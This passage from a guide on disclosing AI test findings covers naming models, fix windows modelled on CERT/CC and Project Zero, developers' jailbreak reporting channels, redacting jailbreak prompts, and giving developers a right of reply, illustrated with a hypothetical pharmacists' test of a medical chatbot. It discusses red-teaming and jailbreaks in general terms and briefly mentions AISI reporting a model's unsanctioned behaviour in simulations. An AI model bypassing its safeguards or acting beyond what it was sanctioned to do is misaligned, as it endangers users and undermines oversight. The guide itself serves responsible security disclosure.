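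The problem is worse when testers depend on developers for access. Testers can find more failures when a company lets them examine its unreleased models, while a company that refuses can appear to have none. Testers can reduce this unfairness by listing the companies that refused them access.

Naming one company can also make a common fault seem unique to that company. If the pharmacists named only Corvane when four other assistants gave the same advice about warfarin, patients might switch to a product that was no safer.

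Naming a developer may also cost the tester its access to unreleased models.

### NewsGuard's change of policy

NewsGuard has argued publicly both for and against naming models. In 2024, it tested whether chatbots repeated stories from a network of 167 Russian disinformation sites. It left out the chatbots' names and individual scores because it found the problem throughout the industry. In its methodology FAQ, NewsGuard adds that naming a "worst offender" would distract readers from faults that all the models share, such as trouble with breaking news. It also worried about creating "the illusion that the problem could be solved by a single platform".

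This is a good argument against naming one chatbot, but a weak one if the report names them all. A table with ten named scores can show that the fault is widespread and that some chatbots have it much worse. Journalists may still write only about the chatbot with the worst score, but a tester can make that harder by listing the chatbots alphabetically and printing the margins of error.

NewsGuard did give the European Commission and the US government's AI Safety Institute monthly results that named the chatbots, according to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*. Officials could have used these results to press individual companies, but the public couldn't tell whether they did.

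NewsGuard (2025) said it published the names in September 2025 because it now had enough data on each company and the stakes had "grown too high" for anonymity. Matt Skibinski, its chief operating officer, said that NewsGuard had kept the results anonymous "to encourage collaboration with the platforms", but the FAQ gives a different reason.

The announcement didn't specify what collaboration NewsGuard had received in return. Chatbots repeated more falsehoods by the end of the anonymous year, but this doesn't show that anonymity failed, because the chatbots had also stopped refusing prompts. They had refused 31% of prompts a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

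NewsGuard also sells testing to AI companies, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected either decision. A tester planning a series of audits could avoid such doubts by announcing at the start when it will name products, for example once it has 300 responses from each.

### Anonymity as the price of access

Sometimes companies will take part in a test only if the organisers withhold their names. In 2023, about 2,200 people attacked chatbots from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers anonymised the models. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the companies would not have joined without the White House's involvement, and the final report was still unlikely to compare them. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, where the event took place, said, "We have agreements that are more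 constraining than I'd like."

Most of the participants CyberScoop interviewed noticed large differences in how well the models resisted attack. CyberScoop reported that NVIDIA's model had more protections and that at least one other model, which it didn't name, had few or none. The public therefore learned which company had done well without learning which one might have done badly. The lack of safeguards could have an innocent explanation, since a company might have entered a stripped-down model that it would never sell in that state.

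The organisers still got something in return for their concession. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming on that scale by itself, and the organisers planned to give researchers the data. A tester in the same position could ask for the anonymity to expire, perhaps after a year or when the developer withdraws the model.

The next year's exercise was more open. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants looked for flaws in a language model that were missing from its model card, the document describing what the model should do. The vendor could accept or reject each report, and independent experts helped settle disputes. The organisers also promised to publish all the data shortly afterwards, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*.

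AISI's practice has also changed, in stages. Until December 2025, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report covered more than 30 systems but still pooled most of the results, because the institute wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. AISI then named the models involved in the incidents it disclosed in August 2026. On 28 September, it put GPT-6 Astra's name in the title of a post about unsanctioned behaviour in simulations, and compared the model with earlier OpenAI models.

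These publications had different purposes, so AISI may well continue to name models in some and not in others. A chart of progress across the industry can be useful without names, but a warning about what one model did is nearly useless unless it names the model, because the companies using it wouldn't know that the warning concerned them.

### Fix windows in software

Publishing a report before the developer has repaired the flaw can help attackers. Software security has two well-known sets of rules for when to publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' products and Google's own. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and on the rules of Google Project Zero (2019), which the team last updated in July 2025.

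| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the report, with or without a patch | 90 days if there is no fix; otherwise, 30 days after the fix |
| Extension | Negotiable, for example if the repair requires changing a technical standard | 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix within that time |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably earlier, with no set number of days | 7 days |
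| Vendor won't fix the flaw | The 45 days still apply | Publishes the details with an assessment of the vendor's response |

Under Project Zero's rules, if a vendor releases a fix on day 40, Project Zero normally publishes the details on day 70, which gives users a month to install the fix. If the vendor hasn't released a fix by day 90 and doesn't expect to soon, Project Zero publishes then. A fix that arrives during the 14-day extension delays publication to day 120 at the latest.

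Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date, when many fixes took over six months and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during an extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, before a patch was available. Google made only ten exceptions to its deadlines in about 2,100 cases. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, but they suggest that vendors take a deadline seriously when the researcher almost never moves it.

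In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early public notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and publishes the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details at that point (Willis, 2025). The main aim is to help companies that build on other companies' components. A chip maker may have a repair ready long before phone makers include it in their own updates, and phone makers who see the public notice know to ask for it.

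Willis concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws nobody else can fix. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed a macOS flaw that the team had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

AI testers could use the same idea, because many companies build their products on another developer's model. The pharmacists could announce in May that they had reported a drug-safety flaw in Corvane Assistant and would publish the details on 25 June. A hospital using Corvane's model on its website could add its own warning in the meantime. The notice would give attackers very little, since they can already assume that some flaw exists. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

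### Why a model flaw may have no fix date

A software vendor can usually point to the update that fixed a vulnerability, but an AI developer may only cut a failure rate from, say, 14% to 3%, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a fix. The developer may also block the reported prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, or reintroduce the weakness in the next version. The tester should therefore tell the developer at the outset what result would count as a fix, and set a publication date that doesn't depend on the developer achieving it.

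Developers and testers also disagree about how long repairs take. According to Barton-Cooper, Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and his co-author, Adam Gleave, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both could be right about different flaws. A filter may stop a known trick within days, but it's unlikely to enable a chatbot to recognise propaganda in general.

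When an AI company changes a model it hosts, every user gets the new version at once, so testers don't need to add 30 days for users to install it, as they might for software. A fix window is less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can do little more than warn the companies that host them.

For many failures, delaying publication so the developer can make a fix does more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 patients a month ask Corvane's assistant about warfarin in one of the two wordings that failed 61% of the time. If the pharmacists kept quiet for 90 days, about 1,800 patients would get a dangerous answer. A public warning wouldn't reach all of them, but keeping quiet wouldn't protect anyone, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that the assistant gives bad advice about ibuprofen. In such cases, the developer needs only a few days before publication to respond to the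 finding.

AI testers shouldn't copy everything Project Zero does when they find a working jailbreak. The team publishes technical details at the deadline even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. It argues that this barely helps attackers, because turning most of its reports into an attack would take substantial further work. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, since anyone can paste it into the chatbot. A tester can still keep to the deadline by naming the product and describing the problem without publishing the prompt.

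### Where a tester can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' reporting channels in August 2026. They distinguish jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from those that get it to help with cyberattacks.

| Developer | Channel | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons jailbreaks | OpenAI must accept the tester, who signs a nondisclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
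| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty programme | Anthropic must accept the tester, who may not disclose even repaired flaws without its consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Reporting programme for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no nondisclosure agreement; the tester may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No way to track a report, and no promise of action |
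| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Does not apply |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | No stated terms; a report Barton-Cooper sent in October 2025 received only an automated reply |

This is a critical account by two people who have reported such flaws, and companies can change their terms at any time, so a tester should read the current version. The bounty terms matter most to anyone who hopes to publish, because a tester who joins one of the weapons programmes may permanently lose the right to disclose what they submit. They would have to weigh this against the reward and direct access to the right staff.

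Barton-Cooper attributes Anthropic's more open terms for cyber jailbreaks to outside pressure, after concerns about Fable 5's cyber capabilities reportedly led the US government to suspend access to the model. Anthropic could reply that answers about weapons call for more secrecy. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers confidential indefinitely, but not stopping a tester from saying, once the flaw is fixed, that it existed and how long the fix took.

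### Proposals for coordinating disclosure

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a standard flaw report. The tester would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and add tags to help the developer decide what to fix first. A common form would also make it easier to notice when testers find the same flaw in several models.

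Under the proposal, each developer would run a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Testers could report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced and repaired the flaw. Longpre and Appel note that this isn't possible when a company provides only an email address, as many do, but is possible on platforms run by HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence. People from all three organisations helped write the paper, so they have some stake in the recommendation, though it makes sense regardless.

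The central body they propose, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would notify hosting services, app makers and government agencies as well as developers. It would also consider requests for more time to fix sensitive flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose two stages. They want developers to take four steps now:

- limit nondisclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, so that testers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can tell governments and other affected developers;
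- publish the criteria for rating a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, not just during short contests;
- share jailbreak data and repairs with other developers regularly, and say publicly how much they use the Frontier Model Forum's existing agreement for this.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports and grade them by a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help testers publish under their own names, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

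Those statistics would make naming routine, since a company would appear because its model had a confirmed flaw, not because a particular tester had picked it. But a model with more testers would still get more reports, so the clearinghouse would need to publish some measure of how much testing each model received.

The two proposals agree on the central body, but CERT/CC and Project Zero, both experienced in handling software vulnerabilities, disagree about sharing reports before publication. CERT/CC generally shares them with anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, often including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. Project Zero by default doesn't share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs. CERT/CC's approach fits jailbreaks better, since a prompt that works on five companies' models needs five repairs. But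 the risk of a leak is also greater with jailbreaks, because one archive could hold working attacks on every leading model. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting each prompt once the affected developers have it.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends reports into CERT/CC's coordination process, but developers can decline to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports because acknowledging them in writing could help someone who later sues for negligence. Reporting through an outside body would weaken this incentive to ignore reports, because that body would have its own dated record that the developer knew of the failure.

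### Publishing the evidence without the attack

Early in 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what testers should and should not share as an open question. In July, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). The institute recommended that testers be as open as possible by default, but withhold hazardous data, attack methods, and test questions that developers could use for training. How much testers reveal should depend on whether the reader is the public, a trusted body such as a government, or the developer, who may need every detail.

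A public report on a jailbreak can still contain a good deal:

- the broad category of harm, such as cybercrime;
- the usual details of the model, trials, failure rate and marking;
- how the testers created and checked their prompts, in general terms;
- an example with the dangerous parts removed;
- what the testers withheld, and why.

A redacted example might read, "The assistant agreed to help, gave six steps [removed], and offered to explain the fourth in more detail." Readers learn that the model gave instructions on a forbidden subject, but they can't follow them. The Canadian institute also suggests synthetic examples, which are invented questions that resemble the real ones. These should illustrate only the subject of the real questions, because even a harmless question could reveal how to get round the model's refusals if it used the same trick.

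Readers who can't see the prompts have to trust the tester, so someone else should have the full set. The tester could give the prompts to a second team of vetted researchers, who would repeat the test and publish their own failure rate. The tester could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the tester releases the prompts years later, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. The hash doesn't show whether the answers were dangerous, so it can't replace the second team.

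Sometimes a model's name is itself sensitive. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but it didn't name the models. The names would help companies choosing a model, but they would also help someone looking for the easier target. If a jailbreak takes minutes, naming the weaker model does little harm, because an attacker could quickly try them all. If it takes experts days, the name could save an attacker a lot of work, so the tester has a better reason to wait for a repair before publishing it.

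Harmless prompts can also become less useful as tests once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. The Canadian institute warns that withholding a few questions isn't enough, since a developer can generate many similar ones from those already published. A tester who plans to repeat an audit should therefore keep a large share of the questions private and publish enough for readers to judge whether the questions are fair.

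Project Zero releases full technical details after a fix because other defenders learn from them. The case for publishing jailbreaks in full is weaker, because they may still work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Testers may need to withhold some prompts for years after the original developer has fixed the problem.

### Applying the choices to three cases

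The table assumes a second tester has reproduced each failure. The numbers of days are suggestions based on the software rules. They start from 45 days because users of a hosted model do not need time to install a repair.

An early warning about the biological answer does little for ordinary users, since they can't protect themselves from an attacker by switching chatbots. The tester can therefore wait longer to name the product than with bad medical advice. But a developer that doesn't fix the problem shouldn't be able to keep it secret indefinitely.

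| Case | Name the model? | When to publish? | How much detail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats a false news claim | Yes, along with every other product tested, including those that did well | After a few working days for the developer's answer; no fix window | Failure rates, full answers with a fact check, and a fair sample of prompts; keep the rest for the next audit |
| One jailbreak works on several developers' models | Yes, all affected models together, with a list of comparable models not tested | Tell every developer on the same day and set one date, 45 days later; allow one 14-day extension if a developer commits to a repair; publish sooner if attackers already use the jailbreak | Category of harm, failure rate for each model and redacted examples; give the prompts only to the developers and vetted researchers while any major model remains vulnerable |
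| A model gives a dangerous biological answer | After a repair; if there is none within 90 days, name the product unless independent biosecurity experts advise that this would help an attacker | Tell the developer and a responsible government body the same day; publish after the repair or at 90 days | Only the broad category, the experts' judgement of severity and whether the developer has made a repair; no prompts or answers, and no failure rate if it would point attackers to the weakest model |

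## Giving the developer a chance to reply

Before naming a model, a tester should show the developer the finding and ask for a response. The developer may know things the tester can't find out, for example that a filter failed that week or that the tester's account was still on an old version. Readers also benefit from seeing the developer's side. A right of reply doesn't let the developer decide whether the report is approved, and it need not include time to fix the problem before publication.

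### How Gender Shades gave notice

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. On 19 December, they sent the three companies a draft that named none of them and told them when the study would come out. The companies had 52 days' notice before The New York Times published their names on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the study at a conference on 24 February.

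The draft left out the companies' names, so each company could examine the method without seeing its rivals' names beside their scores. The researchers kept their photographs private, so no company could tune its software to them. IBM responded with results from an updated version of its software, which Buolamwini presented when the study came out. Face++ seems to have been the least responsive, though a later comparison of the companies' reactions covered only English-language sources.

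Seven weeks would be too long for most chatbot tests, because the developer might replace the model in the meantime. But AI testers can still announce a date, publish the names and show a company's answer beside the original finding, as the researchers did.

### Whom to contact

The tester should write to the developer's press office and also to its channel for reporting flaws, if that channel's terms allow publication. A press officer can supply a statement but probably can't reproduce a failure. If a hospital's website runs on Corvane's model, the pharmacists should write to both the hospital and Corvane, since either one's instructions to the model could have caused the failure.

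Companies that test security software have detailed rules for contacting vendors, set out in the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). The standard comes from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include both testers and vendors. AMTSO keeps a shared list of contacts and advises testers to record whom they contacted, how and when. Testers who write to vendors directly must contact them all at about the same time, so that none has much longer to prepare than the others.

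AMTSO also requires testers to share their plan at least five business days before a test begins. This would be a mistake for most tests of public chatbots, because a developer that knew the subject and date could adjust its product. AMTSO forbids vendors from changing a product with the specific intent of affecting a test, but intent is hard to prove, and AI developers haven't agreed to any such rule. A chatbot tester should finish the test before contacting the developer.

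A sudden, large change in results is one good reason to contact the developer sooner. If a product's detection rate falls from 90% to 0% in a month, AMTSO expects the tester to contact the vendor and look for a fault in the test. If Corvane's assistant suddenly returned blank answers to half the pharmacists' questions, the testers should ask Corvane about it before counting the blanks as failures.

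### What to send

The developer needs to see every serious claim the tester plans to make, including the harshest. If the headline will call the assistant dangerous, a letter that mentions only "some inaccuracies" doesn't give the developer a fair chance to reply. The BBC's *Guidance* on the right of reply says journalists don't normally have to volunteer that their evidence comes from secret filming, but should answer questions as honestly and openly as fairness demands. A tester could likewise keep the names of its test accounts private, but shouldn't mislead a developer that asks whether the report will name the company.

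The pharmacists might write to Corvane on 11 May:

> We tested Corvane Assistant 3.1 from 4 to 6 May, using the free tier in the UK with web search on. We asked whether a person on warfarin may take ibuprofen, in twelve wordings, 50 times each. In 84 of 600 responses, the assistant called the combination safe or left out the risk of bleeding. Two wordings produced 61 of these failures. Our report will call these answers dangerous. We attach those two wordings, ten failed responses in full, screenshots of our settings and our marking rules. Please tell us by 5 p.m. on 20 May if anything here is wrong, and send us your evidence. Please also tell us about any change you have made or plan to make, with its date. We will publish on 21 May, or sooner if the finding becomes public. We will print up to 300 words of your answer unedited and link to the rest. We will consider every correction, but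 we will not ask you to approve the text.

The screenshots serve the same purpose as AMTSO's configuration audit, which lets a vendor taking part in a test check that the tester set up its product properly. The tester should also make sure the developer agrees on which product was tested. Stanford researchers who compared legal-research tools in 2024 had a dispute with a developer over this after publishing.

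The letter contains only two of the twelve wordings. AMTSO accepts that testers may share only part of their evidence, provided an experienced vendor can use it to check how its product performed. Ten full responses and the two worst wordings should be enough for Corvane to find the problem. The pharmacists can use the other ten wordings later to see whether it fixed anything else. For a jailbreak, however, the developer needs the complete prompt and should receive it through a secure channel.

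### How long to allow

Established rules differ a good deal on timing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asks auditors to allow "a reasonable period of time" in *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, part of its government auditing standards. Ofcom (2017), Britain's broadcasting regulator, says people and organisations accused of wrongdoing or incompetence should normally get "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". The BBC likewise sets no fixed period and says how much time is fair depends on the circumstances, including the nature and complexity of the allegations.

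The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission warns consumers about dangerous household goods. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to notify a manufacturer before releasing information from which the public could readily identify the company.

| Rule | Time to respond | Can the company or organisation stop publication? |
|---|---|---|
| US government audits | A reasonable period | No |
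| AMTSO's security tests | The tester decides, and should allow more time for larger tests | No, unless the test plan lets vendors opt out |
| US product safety, section 6(b) | At least 15 days, plus 5 if the agency rejects a claim of inaccuracy; less if public health and safety require it | Only through a court |
| British broadcasting | Appropriate and timely | No |
| EU AI Act, action by regulators | Normally at least 10 working days | Only through a court |

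The EU rules bind public authorities, not private testers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, before the European Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose AI model, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. Article 94 gives these providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision, which is where the ten working days come from. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. If a tester passes a finding to a regulator, the developer may get a second, more formal chance to contest it.

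A private tester could give the developer about five working days to reply to a simple test of a public chatbot, and ten for a complicated test of an AI agent, where the developer may need to search its logs. If people are already getting dangerous advice, two working days is enough. The tester can extend the deadline once if the developer gives a specific reason, such as a log search that will finish on Friday, but not if the developer says only that it is looking into the problem.

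By that standard, the pharmacists gave Corvane too long to reply. At the earlier rate of 1,000 questions a month in the two bad wordings, about 200 patients would get a dangerous answer in the ten days between the letter and publication. Asking for a reply by 13 May and publishing the next day would have reduced that to about 60. The pharmacists' main reason to wait longer would be doubt about the finding, which they should have resolved before writing to Corvane.

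### Whether a chance to reply delays warnings

Section 6(b) is the best-known example of a reply procedure that may have led to deaths. According to *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, the CPSC knew of at least 19 deaths connected with Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, but publicly warned only about "inclined sleep products". Gregg thinks section 6(b) was the likely reason the warning didn't name the product.

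The agency then accidentally sent unredacted data to the magazine Consumer Reports. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the product the day before the magazine published its story, and Fisher-Price recalled it four days after the story appeared.

The agency can overrule a company's objections, and a court can block the release only if the agency failed to take reasonable steps to make sure the information was accurate and fair. Gregg therefore exaggerates when he says the law gives companies an effective veto. Companies very rarely sue, according to a fact sheet hosted by the law firm Mintz (2020), but they may not need to if the threat of a lawsuit makes the agency cautious.

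The law's 15-day and 5-day periods are minimums, and the law sets no general limit on how long the agency may spend considering objections. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023), the process often takes many years. Gregg quotes a 2017 report in which the CPSC complained that many manufacturers send extensive comments. Staff must review these comments and, if they disagree with them, notify the company again. A company can also ask for a new notice every time the agency releases the same information.

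CPSC (2026) now denies operating under a "gag rule" and says it issued a record number of safety warnings on its own initiative in the previous year. These warnings show that the agency can act under the present law, but not how long each one took. The agency proposed changes to its section 6(b) rules in 2014 and 2023 but later withdrew both proposals (CPSC, 2025).

Private testers can avoid most of this trouble by allowing one round of comments and setting the publication date in their first letter. They also don't have to prove before publishing that they have answered every objection. But the Rock 'n Play case shows the danger of publishing a vague statement while waiting for a company to reply. If the pharmacists told patients only that "some chatbots" give bad advice about warfarin, Corvane's users wouldn't know that the warning applied to them.

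### Quick patches and pressure

A developer can use the notice period to fix only the prompts it has seen. For example, Bing dropped its AI summaries for the queries that failed in NPR's tests, but this didn't show whether it handled propaganda better in general.

A narrow fix can greatly improve a score. If Corvane blocked only the two wordings in the letter, the failure rate on the original 600 trials would fall from 14% to about 4%, even if the assistant did no better on the other ten wordings. Corvane could then truthfully tell reporters that it had cut failures on the pharmacists' test by more than two-thirds.

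The pharmacists should already have a second tester's results by then. They should publish the original rate with its date, and add any later rate as a separate figure. If they have time, they can try the unseen wordings again before publication.

Developers can also use the notice period to put pressure on the tester. A company might threaten to sue, complain to the tester's funders, or give a friendly reporter its own version of the story first. The pharmacists' letter therefore reserves the right to publish early. The pharmacists should also handle all contact in writing and have the same two people read every message, so that a senior colleague can't quietly agree to soften the report.

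Subtle pressure is harder to deal with. OpenAI's feedback on METR's Hugging Face investigation led METR to change the report's emphasis and tone as well as correct errors. Developers asked for comments will usually suggest some reasonable wording changes, and accepting all of them could make a report milder even if no facts change. One way to prevent this is to accept wording changes only where the original was inaccurate or unclear.

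These risks are real, but withholding notice can leave errors in the report that the developer would easily spot but others would almost certainly miss. A tester who has saved the evidence and set the publication date loses little by asking the developer to comment.

### Sorting the developer's answer

A single letter from a developer may contain several kinds of statement, and the tester needs to handle each one differently. Corvane might send the pharmacists all of these:

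| Corvane's statement | Kind | What the pharmacists should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Web search was off, not on, in your test." | Factual objection | Check the saved records, and correct the draft if Corvane is right |
| "We ran your two wordings 500 times and found nine failures." | New evidence | Ask for the responses, version, settings and dates; repeat the test if the difference remains unexplained |
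| "We will improve medication answers in June." | Promise to fix | Print it as a promise, with the date, and say that nobody outside Corvane has tested the change |
| "The assistant was right 86% of the time, and we tell users to ask a doctor." | Objection to the conclusion | Print it and explain why they agree or disagree |

GAO's rules require auditors to change their report if they find an objection valid and the evidence for it sufficient and appropriate. If they disagree with the objection, they must explain why in the report. The CPSC judges companies' comments by how specific, complete and credible they are, according to Mintz. AMTSO allows testers to require some proof with each dispute. By any of these standards, a developer's reply that "our internal testing does not support your findings" would not be enough to change a reported number.

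Corvane's nine failures in 500 would be much stronger evidence. A rate of 1.8% is so far below the pharmacists' 61% that chance can't explain the difference. Corvane may have tested a newer version, used different settings or marked the answers more leniently. If it sends the 500 responses, the pharmacists can mark a sample themselves and quickly check whether its marking was more lenient. If it refuses, they should print its figure and say they couldn't check it.

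The developer's promises are worth including in the report because users may want to know what will happen next. GAO also wants auditors to report planned corrective actions. But it would be wrong to write that Corvane "has fixed" the problem when it has only said that it will.

When Google complained about what NPR counted as a failure, it was mainly objecting to the conclusion. A tester and a company can agree that the responses are genuine and still disagree about what counts as a failure. The tester should then keep the definition it chose before the test and show readers examples. Changing the definition for one company after seeing the results would be unfair to the others.

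Disputes are simpler to settle in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, then let them contest their scores before publication. A company that thought it deserved a point could show the researchers the public document that contained the information. Chatbot testers can borrow part of this method by numbering their findings and asking the developer to respond to each one, but they can't settle a disputed failure rate by looking up a document.

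### Treating competing developers equally

In a comparison of several models, challenges from only some developers can distort the scores. Suppose two chatbots each gave 50 bad answers out of 300, and the markers also wrongly counted ten good answers from each as failures. If one developer successfully challenges those ten errors and the other doesn't reply, the first chatbot will have a failure rate of 17% and the second 20%, though they performed equally well.

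The tester can prevent this by applying every accepted objection to all the models. If a developer shows that the markers misunderstood a type of answer, the tester should re-mark that type of answer for every model. The tester should also re-check a random sample of the answers that passed, because no developer will complain about a failure the markers missed.

AMTSO lets testers offer previews and disputes only to clients who pay for extra services, provided the test plan says so. If a tester limits who can dispute results and only some vendors take part, it must disclose this next to the scores. AI testers shouldn't restrict previews and disputes to paying clients, because those companies would get errors in their scores corrected while errors in their rivals' scores remained. Vendors outnumbered test laboratories in the group that wrote the standard, but the rule allowing paid access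 seems to favour the laboratories, which earn money from such services.

A right of reply also shouldn't let developers withdraw from the test. AMTSO lets vendors ask to be left out of a test, but the tester doesn't have to agree unless its plan offered that option. If developers could withdraw after seeing their results, those with bad results would tend to leave, and the published average would look better than the real one. If a tester must offer withdrawal to get access, the deadline should fall before anyone sees a score, and the tester should publish the names of the developers that withdrew.

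### When the developer doesn't answer

If an audited organisation refuses to comment or can't do so within a reasonable time, GAO lets the auditors publish without comments and say that the organisation provided none. A tester can do the same after sending one reminder and checking that the letter went to the right address. The report should state exactly what happened, because "Corvane declined to comment" means something different from "Corvane did not respond to messages sent on 11 and 18 May". An automatic acknowledgement is neither a refusal to comment nor a failure to respond.

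A developer's silence isn't an admission, because its lawyers may have told it to say nothing, or the message may have gone unread. The tester still needs to consider what objections the developer would probably have raised, such as that the test used an old version or an unusual setting, and address them in the report.

AMTSO doesn't accept late submissions as official comments, although it may investigate their claims. It also warns vendors, on its form for comments at the end of a test, that they can't change a comment later. This stops a company from rewriting its answer after seeing the public reaction. Testers who publish online can still add a late answer below the original text, with the date it arrived.

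### Printing the answer and showing what changed

The developer's answer should be easy for readers to find. A short answer can go directly below the finding, and a long one in an appendix with a fair summary in the main text. GAO accepts either a full copy of written comments or a summary. If officials comment only orally, the auditors must write a summary and let the officials check it for accuracy. A tester who interviews a developer by phone should do the same.

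AMTSO allows the tester one response to each published comment. The limit is sensible because a long exchange would obscure the finding and give the last word to whoever had more time. If Corvane writes that its assistant was right 86% of the time, the pharmacists might respond in two sentences that the figure is correct, and that patients who used the two bad wordings got a dangerous answer more than half the time.

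The tester should also publish a list of changes made because of the developer's comments. GAO doesn't ask for this when the comments are technical, meaning they concern points of fact or editing. Its auditors may disclose that they received such comments, but don't have to. AI testers have good reason to go further, because readers often suspect that a developer has influenced the report.

OpenAI did something similar when it was the one receiving comments. It had asked outside assessors to review how it estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. OpenAI says it recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for those it did not. A tester can put the same information in a short table:

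| Corvane's request | Decision | Change to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the web search setting | Accepted after checking the screenshots | "On" changed to "off"; no effect on the failure rate |
| Replace "dangerous" with "incomplete" | Rejected, because 52 of the 84 answers called the combination safe | None |
| Mention the advice to ask a doctor | Accepted | One sentence added beside the example |

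The last column matters most because it shows readers whether the changes affected the finding. The tester can also keep the unedited draft in case someone later disputes the list.

### How asking for comment helps against a defamation claim

A developer that thinks a report is false may sue for defamation. Truth is usually the strongest defence. A tester that got something wrong may still have a defence if it behaved responsibly, and asking the developer for comment helps to show that it did.

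In England and Wales, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives publishers a defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The House of Lords had earlier listed ten relevant factors in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*, including whether the journalist sought the claimant's comment and whether the article gave the gist of the claimant's side. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the Supreme Court said that asking for comment wasn't strictly a requirement under the 2013 Act, but that courts would always at least consider a failure to ask, which could be enough to defeat the defence.

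American law protects publishers more strongly. A company that a court treats as a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Failing to ask for comment doesn't prove this alone, but in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could support a finding of actual malice. A dated letter inviting corrections makes it harder to show that the publisher avoided the truth deliberately.

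The same letter can also count against a tester who ignores the developer's reply. If Corvane sent logs proving that the pharmacists had used another company's product, and the pharmacists published anyway, a court would probably treat those logs as strong evidence against them. Testers should therefore record how they checked each serious objection, including those they reject. Anyone who receives a legal threat should consult a lawyer in the relevant country before replying.

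### If the developer says the tester used an old version

Suppose Corvane had replied on 20 May: "You tested version 3.1. We replaced it with 3.2 on 7 May, so your findings are out of date." The pharmacists should first check their records. If the saved pages show version 3.1 throughout, Corvane and the pharmacists are both right, which leaves the question of what the finding means for people using the assistant now.

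They should then ask Corvane for evidence of the change, such as release notes, and ask whether anyone still has access to version 3.1. Companies often move their own website to a new version while business customers stay on the old one for months. If the hospital's website still runs on 3.1, the finding still applies to its patients.

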